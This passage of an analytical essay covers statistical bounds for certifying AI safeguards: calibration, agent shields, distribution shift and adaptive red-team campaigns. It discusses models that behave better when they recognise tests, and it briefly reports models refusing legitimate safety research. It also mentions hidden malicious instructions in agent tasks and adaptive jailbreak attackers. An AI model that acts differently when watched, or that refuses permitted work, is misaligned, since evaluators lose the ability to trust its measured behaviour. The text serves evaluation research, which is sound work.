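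The remaining option is to train the network so that it depends on fewer attempts. A procedure that can rebuild its result from part of the sample is a compression scheme. *On the connection between compression learning and scenario based optimization* (Margellos, Prandini and Lygeros, 2014) connected these schemes with scenario programs. Deep networks had no such scheme until recently, according to *Sample Compression for Self Certified Continual Learning* (2025). *The Pick-to-Learn Algorithm* (Paccagnan, Campi and Garatti, 2023) supplied one that works with any training method. As *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) describes it, the algorithm starts from an initial model and tests it on the whole sample. It moves the attempt that the model handles worst into a training set, trains the model on that set alone, and tests again. It repeats this until the model handles every attempt outside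 the set. The size of the set then replaces s.

If a developer runs Pick-to-Learn on 3,000 attempts and it stops after picking 50, the limit is 2.5%. Lowering that to 0.1% with the same 50 picks would take about 74,000 attempts. The initial model must come from other data, and the certificate covers only the model trained on the picked attempts. Fine-tuning that model on the rest would void the certificate. The advantage is that the developer doesn't have to set aside any attempts for testing. Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues emphasize this for controllers built from scarce data in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (2025). For fine-tuned judges, *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) instead bases its certificates on how far the learned changes can be compressed.

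### Fresh attempts kept for testing only

For most language model safeguards, it is simpler to tune on one set of attempts and test on another. Once the developer freezes the safeguard, it doesn't depend on the new attempts, so the Clopper-Pearson bound applies however it was tuned. A network fine-tuned on 3,000 attempts and then tested on 3,000 fresh ones has a 95% upper limit on its failure rate of 0.10% if it misses none, 0.16% if it misses one and 0.35% if it misses five.

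The test attempts have to be new in substance. If a tester writes 6,000 prompts from 60 templates and splits them at random, nearly every template will appear on both sides of the split, and the test will measure how well the safeguard handles familiar templates. Splitting by template avoids this, but the developer then has to treat prompts from the same template as related trials.

### One calibrated threshold on top of any model

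A safeguard can fail a test on fresh attempts. A developer can instead use those attempts to set a single threshold. This always gives a limit on misses, but the false alarm rate remains uncertain. The approach is a case of conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn any model's outputs into predictions with a controlled error rate.

The developer sets aside a calibration sample and trains the model on other data. A nonconformity score measures how badly the model handles each calibration case, and the developer picks a cut-off near the top of the ordered scores. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (Calafiore, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts a number ŷ, with the size of the error as the score. If the cut-off is q, the prediction for a new case is the interval from ŷ − q to ŷ + q, which misses the true value only if the error exceeds q.

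For a safeguard, the model can be a fine-tuned network that rates how harmful each conversation looks. Attempts with low ratings are the badly handled ones. As with the one-setting monitor, the developer ignores the k lowest-rated of N calibration attempts and sets the threshold at the next lowest rating. By the same symmetry argument, the average miss rate is (k + 1)/(N + 1) if the attempts are exchangeable and no two ratings are equal.

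O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, prove that this is a scenario program with one variable. Writing Rᵢ for the nonconformity score of attempt i, the program is:

minimize q, subject to Rᵢ ≤ q for all but k of the N attempts.

The calibration attempts affect only q, so the problem they define is convex however complicated the network is. Under suitable conditions, scenario theory bounds the average violation probability by (k + d)/(N + 1) for d variables and k discarded scenarios. Setting d to 1 gives the conformal result.

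The average is taken over repeated exercises in which the developer draws a new calibration sample each time. A developer who calibrates once and then handles a million requests needs to know the miss rate of the one threshold in use. Suppose the developer has 3,000 calibration attempts and wants an average miss rate of 0.1%, which allows k = 2. In 42% of such exercises, the threshold will miss more than 0.1% of new attempts. O'Sullivan and colleagues use the full distribution of the violation probability to get a guarantee that holds with stated confidence for the sample at hand. This leads back to the Clopper-Pearson equation, which gives a 95% upper limit on the miss rate of 0.21% with k = 2 and 0.10% with k = 0. This guarantee requires i.i.d. attempts, while the average needs only exchangeable ones.

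Calafiore also shows how to combine several thresholds by adding their failure-rate limits and the permitted chances that those limits are wrong. Suppose a system must pass two checks, and for each check we have 97.5% confidence that at most 0.05% of cases fail it. Then we have 95% confidence that at most 0.1% fail either check. The checks can share one calibration sample and need not be independent. With k = 0 for both, the sample needs about 7,400 attempts.

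Calibration cannot make up for a poor network. If the network gives even one calibration attempt a rating typical of harmless conversations, the monitor will flag a large share of ordinary traffic when k = 0. Retraining the network changes all the ratings, so the developer has to calibrate again with new attempts.

### Patching and retesting

When a test finds failures, a developer normally patches the safeguard and tests again, and may go through many versions before one passes. Suppose 20 successive versions all fail on slightly more than 0.1% of attempts. The developer runs 2,995 fresh attempts on each and ships the first version that has no failures. Each version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is 64%.

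The remedy, as when choosing among several builds, is to divide β by the number of versions. With 20 versions and an overall β of 5%, each version has a permitted error of 0.25%, and the number of clean trials it needs is

ln(0.0025)/ln(0.999) ≈ 5,989,

twice the 2,995 for a single version. The correction works even though each patch depends on earlier failures, because the attempts used to test a version are new to it.

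The total number of attempts is usually well below 20 times 5,989. A version that has to pass without a failure is rejected as soon as it fails once, so one with a failure rate of 1% uses about 100 attempts on average. A developer who doesn't want to fix the number of versions in advance can allow an error of β/2 for the first, β/4 for the second and so on. The first version then needs about 3,700 attempts without a failure, and each later version needs about 700 more than the one before, so the twentieth needs about 16,900.

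Reusing old attempts voids the guarantee whatever the value of β. A version patched to block only the exact prompts that failed will pass the same test, even if its true failure rate is still above the limit. Old attempts are useful for training and for checking that a patch hasn't brought back an earlier failure, but they don't count toward N in the final test.

### Certificates built from an agent's logs

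Each of these tests applies to a single version of a system. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, October 2026) presents a certificate that stays valid when the developer replaces the model. It covers AI agents that act by calling tools, such as commands that write or delete files. A filter called a shield sits between the model and the tools and permits or blocks each call. The certificate bounds the probability that any model behind the shield causes irreversible harm during a task.

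An engineer first describes the situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write and whether someone has confirmed the change. Each combination of answers is a state. The engineer also lists the states that each call could lead to. Logs of past tasks show how often each outcome followed each call, and the method considers every set of probabilities close enough to those frequencies. For n recorded outcomes of a call, c possible outcomes and w pairs of states and calls, the absolute differences may add up to at most

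√[(2/n) · ln((2^c − 2)w/β)].

The risk calculation runs backward from the end of the task. With no steps left, the risk is 1 in a harmful state and 0 elsewhere. With j steps left, the risk in state x is

Rⱼ(x) = max Σ q(x′) Rⱼ₋₁(x′),

where the maximum covers every permitted call and every set of probabilities q that the logs leave open, and the sum runs over the possible next states x′. By assuming the worst permitted call at every step, the calculation covers all possible models. The developer can even choose the shield using the same logs, because the probability estimates are valid for all shields at once. No separate test set is needed for this kind of tuning.

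Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a grid of 49 cells with known probabilities. The method used 12,000 logged episodes to build a shield with a certified risk of 7.2%, while the true worst-case risk was 0.9%. In 100 repetitions with new logs, the true risk never exceeded the certified risk.

The next test used a simulated file system and 4,000 logged episodes from a scripted agent that never did anything dangerous. A shield that treated the observed frequencies as exact certified zero risk, yet an adversarial agent caused harm every time. The robust shield blocked the 4.2% of state-call pairs that could lead to harm, and the adversary never succeeded. Baheri and Wei then tested the robust shield with seven controllers: the scripted agent and three small Qwen2.5 language models, each run at two temperatures. About 30% of episodes contained hidden malicious instructions. Up to 84.7%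 of a controller's episodes ended in harm without the shield, but none of the 1,050 episodes did with it. This gives a 95% upper limit on the harm rate of 2% for each controller and 0.29% for their average.

Certifying a small risk from observed frequencies alone takes many observations. With two possible outcomes, 100 pairs and 95% confidence, 4,000 observations of a call leave the probability of each outcome uncertain by about 3.2 percentage points. Reducing that to 0.1 points would take about four million observations. To certify a risk close to zero, the safeguard therefore has to rely mainly on blocking calls that could lead to harm, which can also block useful work.

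The guarantee also depends on the engineer's description. It fails if the list of possible outcomes is incomplete, and it covers only the kinds of harm the engineer defined. The engineer must decide how many observations to use for each call before looking at the logs. Above all, the chosen facts must capture everything about the past that affects what a call will do next. Baheri and Wei tested this by checking whether outcomes also depended on the previous state. When they removed the fact about confirmation, the test detected a problem in four of the seven pairs it could examine. The test cannot prove that a description is complete, and an engineer who improves the description after seeing the result needs separate logs for the certificate.

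## When deployment differs from the test

Every bound so far assumes that the cases in deployment come from the test distribution. Without an assumption about how the two distributions relate, a test with no failures puts no limit on the failure rate in use. Suppose a chatbot fails on every prompt in one particular language, and 1 in 100,000 test prompts is in that language. The chatbot has a 97% chance of passing all 3,000 trials in a test, and the claim that p is at most 0.1% is true for the test distribution. If the developer then releases it in a country where 99% of prompts are in that language, it will fail at least 99% of the time. A larger test doesn't solve this, because the failing language could be rarer still, which is Kaur's point about regions that testers almost never enter.

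### Assumptions that link the test to deployment

Let p be the failure rate in the test distribution, as before, and p′ the failure rate in deployment. One way to link them is to bound the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of cases. If this distance is at most 2%, a topic that makes up 30% of the test can't make up more than 32% of deployment. The failing cases are also a set, so p′ is at most p plus two percentage points. After 3,000 clean trials, the upper limit on p′ is 2.1%.

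A developer could instead assume a cap on how much more likely any case is in deployment than in the test. With a cap of 50, failing cases as a group are at most 50 times as common in deployment, so the limit on the failure rate is 50 × 0.1%, or 5%. The cap allows large changes in the mix of cases, but it requires that every deployment case could have appeared in the test.

Some deployment cases may be wholly new, such as requests that involve a tool the developer added after testing. The test provides no information about them, and they might all fail. If a share η of deployment is new and the rest follows the test distribution, then

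p′ ≤ (1 − η)p + η,

which adds almost the whole of η to the limit. The assumptions also differ in how much a larger test helps:

| Assumption about deployment | Limit after 3,000 clean trials | Limit after 30,000 clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as the test | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| Total variation distance of at most 2% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| No case more than 50 times likelier | 5.0% | 0.5% |
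| 10% new cases, the rest as in the test | 10.1% | 10.0% |

Running ten times as many trials lowers the limit tenfold under the cap, but barely lowers it when the total variation distance is 2% or when 10% of cases are new. In the last two situations, the developer gains more from making the test resemble deployment than from adding trials.

To estimate the total variation distance, a developer can train a classifier to tell test prompts from real ones. On an equal mix of both, the best possible classifier has an accuracy of 50% plus half the distance, so if the distance is 2%, no classifier can exceed 51%. But the developer never knows whether a given classifier is the best possible. An accuracy of 60% shows that the distance is at least 20%, but an accuracy of 50% may only mean that the classifier is poor.

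To estimate the cap, the developer can compare how common each kind of prompt is in the two samples. Suppose medical questions make up 5% of real traffic and 3 of the 3,000 test prompts. The estimated ratio of their share in real traffic to their share in the test is 50, but the 95% interval for their share of the test distribution allows ratios from 17 to about 240. The estimate also averages over all medical questions, while the cap has to hold for every subtype.

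Reviewers can estimate η, the share of new cases, by reading a random sample of real requests. If they find nothing new in 500 requests, the 95% upper limit on η is 0.6%. Combining this sample with the clean test, and allowing each of the two limits a 2.5% chance of error, gives an upper limit of 0.86% on p′, again assuming that the rest of the traffic follows the test distribution. Before a release there is no real traffic, so all these estimates have to come from a pilot or an earlier product.

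The highest ratios are the hardest to estimate because they belong to cases that the test almost never includes. These cases may also have little effect on the total variation distance. If a kind of prompt that always causes a failure makes up 0.01% of the test and 1% of deployment, the failure rate from those prompts is a hundred times higher in deployment, but the total variation distance may be only about one percentage point, which is too small for most classifiers to detect.

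### Altered cases and a budget for change

Scenario theory offers another link between test and deployment, based on how far cases move. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) surrounds each sampled case with a region that contains every altered version an adversary could substitute. A decision fails on a case if it fails on any version in the region, so the adversary may choose the worst version in the region after seeing the decision.

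The calculation resembles the one for requirements added after tuning. Suppose an attacker can shift each detector reading by up to 0.1 in the monitor with ten weights, tuned to catch 1,000 attempts. The lowest total the attacker can reach is the original total minus 0.1 times the sum of the weights' sizes, so the developer can check each attempt exactly. If three attempts determine the weights and the shift would let 12 others get past the monitor, the complexity is 15 and the limit is again 2.87%. The developer can repeat the count for stronger or weaker attackers without retuning the monitor. Tuning can also include a few altered versions of each attempt, and the certificate still covers every shift of up to 0.1.

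Campi and colleagues tried the method on NASA data from 16 flights of a remotely piloted model aircraft, each of which ended in a stall and a recovery. They used 1,350 measurements from 12 of the flights to fit a band that predicts the aircraft's lift. Around each measurement they set a region of possible altered versions, based on how much the data typically vary from flight to flight. With 99.99% confidence, at most 12.0% of new measurements have an altered version outside the band. Fitting the band to 15 altered versions of each measurement made it 18% wider and reduced the limit to 2.9%. In the four remaining flights, 1.9% of measurements fell outside the first band and 0.3% outside the wider one. These figures count only the recorded measurements, not the worst version in each region, so Campi and colleagues multiplied them by four, which is only a guess at the right correction. The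 results, 7.6% and 1.4%, are below the limits.

A second theorem covers a shift of the whole distribution. Imagine pairing test cases with deployment cases so that both distributions keep their correct proportions. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance between partners that any pairing can achieve. An upper limit μ on this distance works like a budget, which may go toward moving many cases a little or a few cases a long way. For any radius R chosen in advance, with confidence 1 − β,

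p′ ≤ ε(s) + μ/R,

where s is the complexity when each region is a ball of radius R. The proof is short. If cases move by μ on average, at most a share μ/R of them can move further than R, and the bound counts all of these as failures. Every other deployment case lies within R of its test partner, so it can fail only if the partner's region contains a failure. The term ε(s) limits how often that happens.

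A larger R reduces μ/R but usually raises s, because larger regions contain more failures. The developer can try several values of R and keep the best result, provided it divides β by the number tried. In one example, Campi and colleagues drew 500 random points from a disk of radius 1 and found the smallest convex shape that contained them all. A new point failed if it lay outside this shape. For a budget of 0.001 and 99.9% confidence, the best of 30 radii was 0.023, which gave a limit of 20.9%. μ/R contributed about 4.3 percentage points of that limit.

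They then calculated the actual failure rate after using the whole budget in two harmful ways. Moving the outermost part of the distribution to the rim of the disk gave a rate of 7.2%, but wasted some of the budget on points that were already outside the shape. Moving only points just inside the edge of the shape to just outside it gave 11.8%. With 2,000 points and a budget of 0.0001, the limit was 6.6% and the two actual rates were 2.6% and 3.7%. In both cases, the limit was less than twice the higher actual rate, which is fairly tight for a limit that has to hold for every starting distribution and every shift within the budget.

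The test cases contain no information about μ. In *Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach*, Pantazis, Mignoni and colleagues (2025) apply the theorem to parking lots that store energy in parked electric cars' batteries. They treat μ as a design parameter and suggest basing it on how much past days have differed. In their simulations, the average violation rate over 40 shifted distributions stayed below the certified limit. This is a mild check because they scaled all 40 shifts to fit within the assumed budget. The developer of a new AI product also lacks the years of records that a parking lot operator can use to judge normal variation.

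### Distances between prompts

Applying the theorem to a chatbot requires a way to measure the distance between prompts. If the chatbot is fixed, ε(s) becomes the ordinary bound on the share of test prompts with a failure anywhere within R. Suppose the distance is the number of replaced words and R is 20. Keeping μ/R at 0.1% then requires a budget μ of 0.02 words per prompt, or one replaced word in every 50 prompts, and real users differ from testers by far more than that.

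The developer would also have to rule out failures throughout each region. With 100,000 possible words, a 20-word prompt has about two million versions with one word replaced and about two trillion with two replaced. Searching some of these versions and finding no failure does not rule out failures among the rest.

The number of words that differ between two prompts is a poor guide to how differently the system will behave. Adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a request, and translating it changes every word but keeps the meaning. A useful distance would have to be small both between prompts that the system treats alike and between the test prompts and what users will send, but edit distance meets neither requirement.

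*Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (Herceg and Antunes, 2026) avoids the radius R for controllers whose losses change gradually. If moving a case by one unit of distance changes the loss by at most L, the shift can raise the average loss by at most Lμ. A yes-or-no failure has no such L because it jumps from 0 to 1. A graded harm score might have one, but it would have to be large because one extra word can turn a refusal into a full answer.

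Researchers usually measure similarity in meaning with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts and tend to be similar for texts with related meanings. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. The average similarity was 0.19 among benchmark prompts and 0.055 between benchmark prompts and user queries. A simpler measure based on word frequencies gave 0.18 and 0.057. Two measures of distance between whole distributions, including a version of the Wasserstein distance, also separated the benchmarks from the queries. By these measures, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the user queries (0.014 to 0.020), so agreement between the benchmarks would not show that either represents deployment.

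These figures can't serve as μ in the theorem. Kaur used a version of the Wasserstein distance that averages over one-dimensional projections of the data, which can give a smaller value than the full distance. Even if the full distance were only 0.02, keeping μ/R at 0.1% would require a radius of 20. If embeddings have length 1, as they often do, no two are more than 2 apart, so every region would contain every possible prompt. The comparison also covers only ordinary use. An attack benchmark may be far from everyday questions and still close to real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

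A more practical option is to list changes to prompts instead of measuring the distance between them. A developer might translate each test prompt into ten languages, put it in the past tense, encode it and place it in a role-play, and count the prompt as a failure if any version succeeds. If no version of 3,000 prompts succeeded, the developer could bound the share of prompts with a successful version at 0.1%. If all but 1% of deployment prompts are listed versions of prompts from the test distribution, p′ is at most 1.1%. The argument is the same as for the Wasserstein theorem, with the unlisted 1% in place of μ/R. Estimating that 1% is as hard as estimating any other share of new cases.

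### Reweighting the test results

If some kinds of prompts are more common in deployment than in the test, a developer can give them more weight. The weight of a case is its likelihood ratio, its probability in deployment divided by its probability in the test. An early application to language models came from Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Risk Control*, a method for choosing a chatbot's standing instructions. It needs scored answers from the test distribution but only unscored prompts from deployment. The steps are:

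- train a classifier to tell the two sets of prompts apart, and use it to calculate a range for each prompt's ratio
- keep each scored case with a probability proportional to its estimated ratio, so that the remaining cases resemble deployment
- compute an ordinary bound from the remaining cases
- loosen the bound to allow for errors in the ratios

Zollo and colleagues tested this with 40,000 scored answers to ordinary requests and 38,961 unscored prompts from a red-team collection. They sought an upper limit on the median toxicity score for the red-team prompts. Without correction, the limit was invalid because it was 0.00078, slightly below the actual median of 0.00083. The corrected limit of 0.01541 was valid but almost 19 times the actual median. A median is much easier to bound than the rate of a rare failure, because it depends on the middle of the distribution, where there is plenty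 of data.

Reweighting barely improves the limit after a test with no failures. If the highest ratio is 50, the second step keeps about 1 in 50 cases, or 60 of the 3,000. Sixty trials without a failure give a 95% limit of 4.9%, almost the same as the 5% from the cap alone. Reweighting helps more when the test produced failures, most of them of kinds that are rare in deployment. Later work has the same difficulty with high ratios. In *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), the sampling-error term grows in proportion to the cap on the weights.

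Many methods limit the weights to keep the results stable. *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for AI agents that operate phones, weights each case by how common its app is in deployment relative to the calibration data, and keeps each weight between a fixed minimum and maximum. If an app is 100 times as common in deployment and the maximum weight is 20, the method counts that app's failures at a fifth of their proper weight. The paper does not claim that its weighting restores the exact guarantee.

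Reweighting also assumes that the same input fails equally often in both settings. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that answer a request only when confident, with a target of 90% correct answers. When the share of requests outside the classifier's scope rose to 30%, accuracy on answered requests fell to 75.3%. Reweighting with exact weights raised it to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. The assumption failed in another experiment, where the requests stayed the same but the correct outcomes for some of them changed. Comparing the inputs did not reveal the change. With a 5% change, recalibrating with new labels restored accuracy but roughly halved the share of requests answered. With a 10% change, the recalibrated system answered nothing. Monitoring detected a 2.5% change within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

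For text, an apparent change in outcomes may be a change in inputs that the weights don't capture. Any method has to turn text into numbers before it can estimate a ratio, and *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that the estimate then doesn't account for whatever the numbers leave out. Two sets of prompts can match in topic, length and language but differ in some detail that affects the model's behavior, such as whether the prompt looks like a test.

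### Systems that respond to signs of being tested

A model that fails only on cases it classifies as real can pass any number of tests that it recognizes as tests. Suppose it classifies a share a of test cases and a share b of deployment cases as real, and fails on those cases at the same rate in testing and deployment. If its overall failure rate in testing is p, its failure rate in deployment, p′, is p × b/a. If the model classifies half the tests and all deployment cases as real, the upper limit on p′ after 3,000 trials without a failure doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. If it classifies only 1 test in 1,000 as real, and still all deployment cases, the limit is 99.8%. The limit therefore depends heavily on a, which developers have no direct way to measure.

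One approach is to ask models whether a transcript comes from a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, with up to five questions about each. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. They report scores from 0.76 to 0.89, with the newest model from each of the three closed-source developers doing best. An AUROC of 0.76 requires a total variation distance of at least 31%, and 0.89 requires at least 53%, compared with 2% in the earlier example.

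These scores measure what models can do when asked, not whether they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. There is separate evidence that they do both. Li and colleagues cite reports that one model reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs on tests for scheming. They also cite experiments in which researchers altered a model's internal signals of test awareness and its safety-related behavior changed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found such signals in all six models it studied. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

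Li and colleagues note that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it concludes that actions in a simulation have no consequences. In the second case, the test overstates how often the model will fail in deployment if the model recognizes real settings. But if it mistakes a real system for a simulation, the same behavior can cause real damage.

Researchers have tried to make tests harder to recognize by building them from real traffic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) summarized real tasks from the UK AI Security Institute's own use of Claude Code, a coding assistant, and reran them in a simulated environment modeled on it. When models saw a real and a simulated transcript side by side, most did worse than chance at picking out the simulated one, and the best was right 62% of the time. This is a large improvement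 in realism, but it doesn't establish a total variation distance of 2%, at which no judge could exceed 52% on such pairs. A true accuracy of 62% implies a distance of at least 13%. Some of that distance may come from differences between the models that wrote the transcripts, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced all the real ones.

An unusual task can make a model suspect a test even in realistic surroundings. In the same study, models acting as research assistants had opportunities to sabotage safety research, and they rated these transcripts as more test-like than transcripts of real use. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models, all from 2025. A preview of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. Souly and colleagues argue that suspicion caused by the task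 may have little effect on a test's validity if the same tasks occur in deployment, since the model would be equally suspicious there. This argument doesn't apply to dangerous situations that have not yet arisen in deployment.

The stated purpose of a task also affected behavior. Both Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with safety research that they described as inappropriate, such as work to reduce a model's autonomy. A failure rate measured under one description of a task may not apply under another, so the test should include the descriptions that real users give.

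In the simulation, the model that plays the user can rewind a conversation and try a different approach if the tested model refuses or voices suspicion. One scenario can therefore have several branches, which complicates counting. Souly and colleagues report results for the last branch, for any branch and for the average. A developer who wants a bound should treat the whole scenario as one trial and count a failure on any branch. Keeping only the branches without suspicion would select trials by their results.

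Another way to use real traffic is to remove the last reply from a real conversation and have the tested model write a new one. Li and colleagues found that this leaves traces of the model that wrote the earlier replies. The identity of that model accounted for 11.25% of the variation in how test-like the real transcripts seemed, and the share stayed between 8.4% and 11.3% after they replaced up to nine messages. They recommend using real conversations from the tested model's own family, which is difficult before a new family's first release.

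Developers can also compare how often a model mentions being tested in safety tests and in real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this comparison for a new model, Beam. Except in a jailbreak test, the rates in its safety tests were in line with those for deployment prompts. Matching rates suggest that obvious cues aren't giving the tests away, but the report warns that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. The rate of such remarks therefore provides evidence that a in the formula is below 1, but the absence of remarks doesn't show that a is close to 1.

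Sampling real conversations after release avoids the need to imitate deployment. If the developer picks 3,000 at random from a month's traffic and a reliable judge finds no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of that month's conversations failed. The model can't single out the sampled conversations if the developer chooses them afterward. The developer gets this evidence only after users have encountered any failures, and applying it to the next month requires assuming that the traffic and the system stay the same.

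## When attackers learn from their attempts

An attacker who gets a refusal can read it, change the request and try again. By attempt 100, the prompt may depend on all 99 earlier replies. Suppose an attacker spends 99 attempts on different disguises for a harmful request, notes which come closest to working, and combines the best in attempt 100. A record of 99 failures followed by a success is then far more likely than a success followed by 99 failures. Exchangeability requires these two records to be equally likely, so the trials are neither exchangeable nor independent. Shuffling the log afterward doesn't help, because the attacker's next attempt will still draw on everything learned so far.

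*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) measured such a change in an automated attacker. By round 12 in each of three runs, the attacker's prompts for a given harmful behavior had become 37% to 39% less varied, and its success rate was above the starting level. Part of the narrowing reflected changes in prompt length, and the study had no comparison group to establish the cause. Still, the later prompts clearly came from a different distribution than the early ones, and they tested a narrower range of attacks than their number suggests. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), cited in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), reported that adaptive attackers have also broken published defenses against jailbreaks and malicious instructions.

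### A limit on one attacker's own attempts

Part of the bound for a fixed system survives. Let pₜ be the probability that attempt t succeeds, given everything that happened in the attempts before it. The attacker's strategy can make pₜ rise or fall in any way, and nobody needs to know its value. Now keep a running score W that starts at 1. After each failed attempt, divide it by 1 − pₜ. After a success, set it to 0 for good. The attempt fails with probability 1 − pₜ, so the expected multiplier is

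(1 − pₜ) × 1/(1 − pₜ) + pₜ × 0 = 1.

The expected score therefore stays at 1 whatever the attacker does. A process whose expected next value always equals its current value is a martingale. If a martingale starts at 1 and never goes below 0, the probability that it ever reaches 1/β is at most β. This result is called Ville's inequality. It holds because if we stop as soon as the score reaches 1/β, the expected final score still can't exceed 1, and it is at least 1/β times the probability of reaching 1/β.

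As long as every attempt has failed, W is the product of the factors 1/(1 − pₜ). Each factor is at least e^pₜ, so W is at least e raised to the sum of the pₜ. If the sum reaches ln(1/β) before any attempt succeeds, W is at least 1/β. The probability that the sum reaches ln(1/β) before any attempt succeeds is therefore at most β.

For β = 5%, ln(1/β) is 2.996. After 3,000 attempts without a success, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the attacker's average chance per attempt was below 2.996/3,000, or about 0.1%, which is the familiar 3/N bound. The slightly lower exact figure of 0.0998% also holds, because for a given average, W is smallest when all the pₜ are equal.

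The limit holds at every attempt simultaneously, so the attacker may stop at any time, for any reason. The developer normally must fix N in advance, but need not here because a single success permanently ends the claim.

The limit covers only the average chance of success over the attempts the attacker has already made. That average is also the future rate if the trials are i.i.d., but not if the attacker learns from them. Suppose the first 2,999 attempts had no chance of success but taught the attacker how the filter works, and attempt 3,000 had a 90% chance and happened to fail. The average chance was 0.03%, well within the limit, yet the next attempt may have a 90% chance of success.

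A limit based on one attacker's failures doesn't apply to the next attacker either. Suppose half of all attackers are novices who never succeed and half are experts who always do. A novice's 3,000 failures give a valid upper limit on that novice's success rate, but the next attacker has a 50% chance of being an expert and breaking the system.

### Counting campaigns

To make a claim about other attackers, the developer has to sample attackers and count each campaign as one trial. An attacker may learn within a campaign, because the only result that counts is whether the campaign produced a success. But the campaigns must be independent of each other. For Kaur, this means starting over with a different operator or random seed and no shared state.

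Suppose 60 attackers, drawn independently from one population, make 50 attempts each and none succeeds. The 95% upper confidence limit on the share of attackers in that population who would succeed within 50 attempts is then 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or 4.9%. If one of the 60 had succeeded, the limit would be 7.7%. Reducing the upper limit to a given value takes as many attackers, all unsuccessful, as it would take prompts, all without a failure, to reach the same limit on a fixed system's failure rate.

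The same 60 campaigns contain 3,000 attempts, and the martingale limit of 0.1% applies to the average chance of success across those attempts. This is consistent with the limit of 4.9% per campaign, since 50 attempts at 0.1% each come to about 5%. But only the 4.9% limit extends to new attackers, because it relies on the attackers having been sampled independently.

A test can give a different impression depending on whether it counts attempts or attackers. In the Gray Swan contest, 2.8% of attempts succeeded, but about a quarter of the contestants broke at least one model. If the contestants were independent, the 95% upper limit on the share of similar people who would break at least one model is about 27%.

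When attackers share discoveries, there are fewer independent trials. If the 60 attackers work in six teams of ten and teammates share everything they learn, there are only six independent trials, and the limit rises from 4.9% to 39%. Automated attackers can share information without the developer's knowledge, as the 1,200 supposedly isolated evaluation agents did.

Sharing also matters after release, when one attacker can publish a method for everyone else to use, so the developer cares about the first success by any attacker. By the exchangeability bound, the probability that all 60 test campaigns fail and at least one of M real attackers then succeeds is at most M/(60 + M). This bound is below 5% only if M is three or less.

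The 4.9% also applies only to a budget of 50 attempts. If an attacker split 500 attempts into ten separate runs of 50, with the same chance of success in each, the limit would be 39%. An attacker who learns could do better, and the test puts no limit on how much better. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that can try out drafts on the defending model before it submits a final attack. More computing power clearly raised success rates, both for attackers that sampled repeatedly and for agents that revised their attacks. The whole run of such an attacker, including all its drafts, counts as one trial.

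The failure rate also depends on the attacker's skill. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) compared more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models and found that more capable models are better attackers. A test with last year's models as attackers therefore doesn't limit the failure rate against this year's, even if the target hasn't changed. The developer has to repeat the test when stronger attackers become available.

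### Could the campaign have found a failure?

Sixty novices who all fail support a valid limit on the success rate of novices. To treat their failure as evidence that the system is safe, the developer needs to know whether they would have succeeded against an unsafe one. Kaur writes q₁ for the probability that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe system and q₀ for the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. A failed campaign multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by

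(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, one failed campaign cuts the odds that the system is unsafe ninefold. If unsafe systems fail on 0.1% of a fixed benchmark's prompts and acceptable systems on 0.05%, the benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to do the same. A failed campaign doesn't change the odds if q₁ and q₀ are equal, as they may be for novices, for whom both may be zero.

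A positive control measures q₁. The developer runs the same kind of campaign, with the same budget, against a reference model known to have the dangerous capability, and records how often the campaign succeeds. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report this success rate. Measuring q₀ is harder because it requires a model known to be acceptable. An upper limit on q₀ is enough, since using it in place of q₀ can only understate the strength of the evidence.

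These estimates need their own error margins. Suppose 18 of 20 campaigns succeed against the unsafe reference and 1 of 20 against the acceptable one. If the observed rates were exact, each failed campaign against the real target would cut the odds that it is unsafe rather than acceptable by a factor of 9.5. But the 95% lower limit on q₁ is 72% and the upper limit on q₀ is 22%, which gives a factor of only 2.8.

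The control also assumes that the reference resembles the target. If only the target recognizes the test and behaves better because of it, q₁ will be too high and the failed campaigns will seem like stronger evidence of safety than they are. The target can also have a flaw that is harder to find than the reference's. Even many failed campaigns do little to rule out a flaw that only one attacker in a hundred would discover.

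### Audits that adapt and stop at any time

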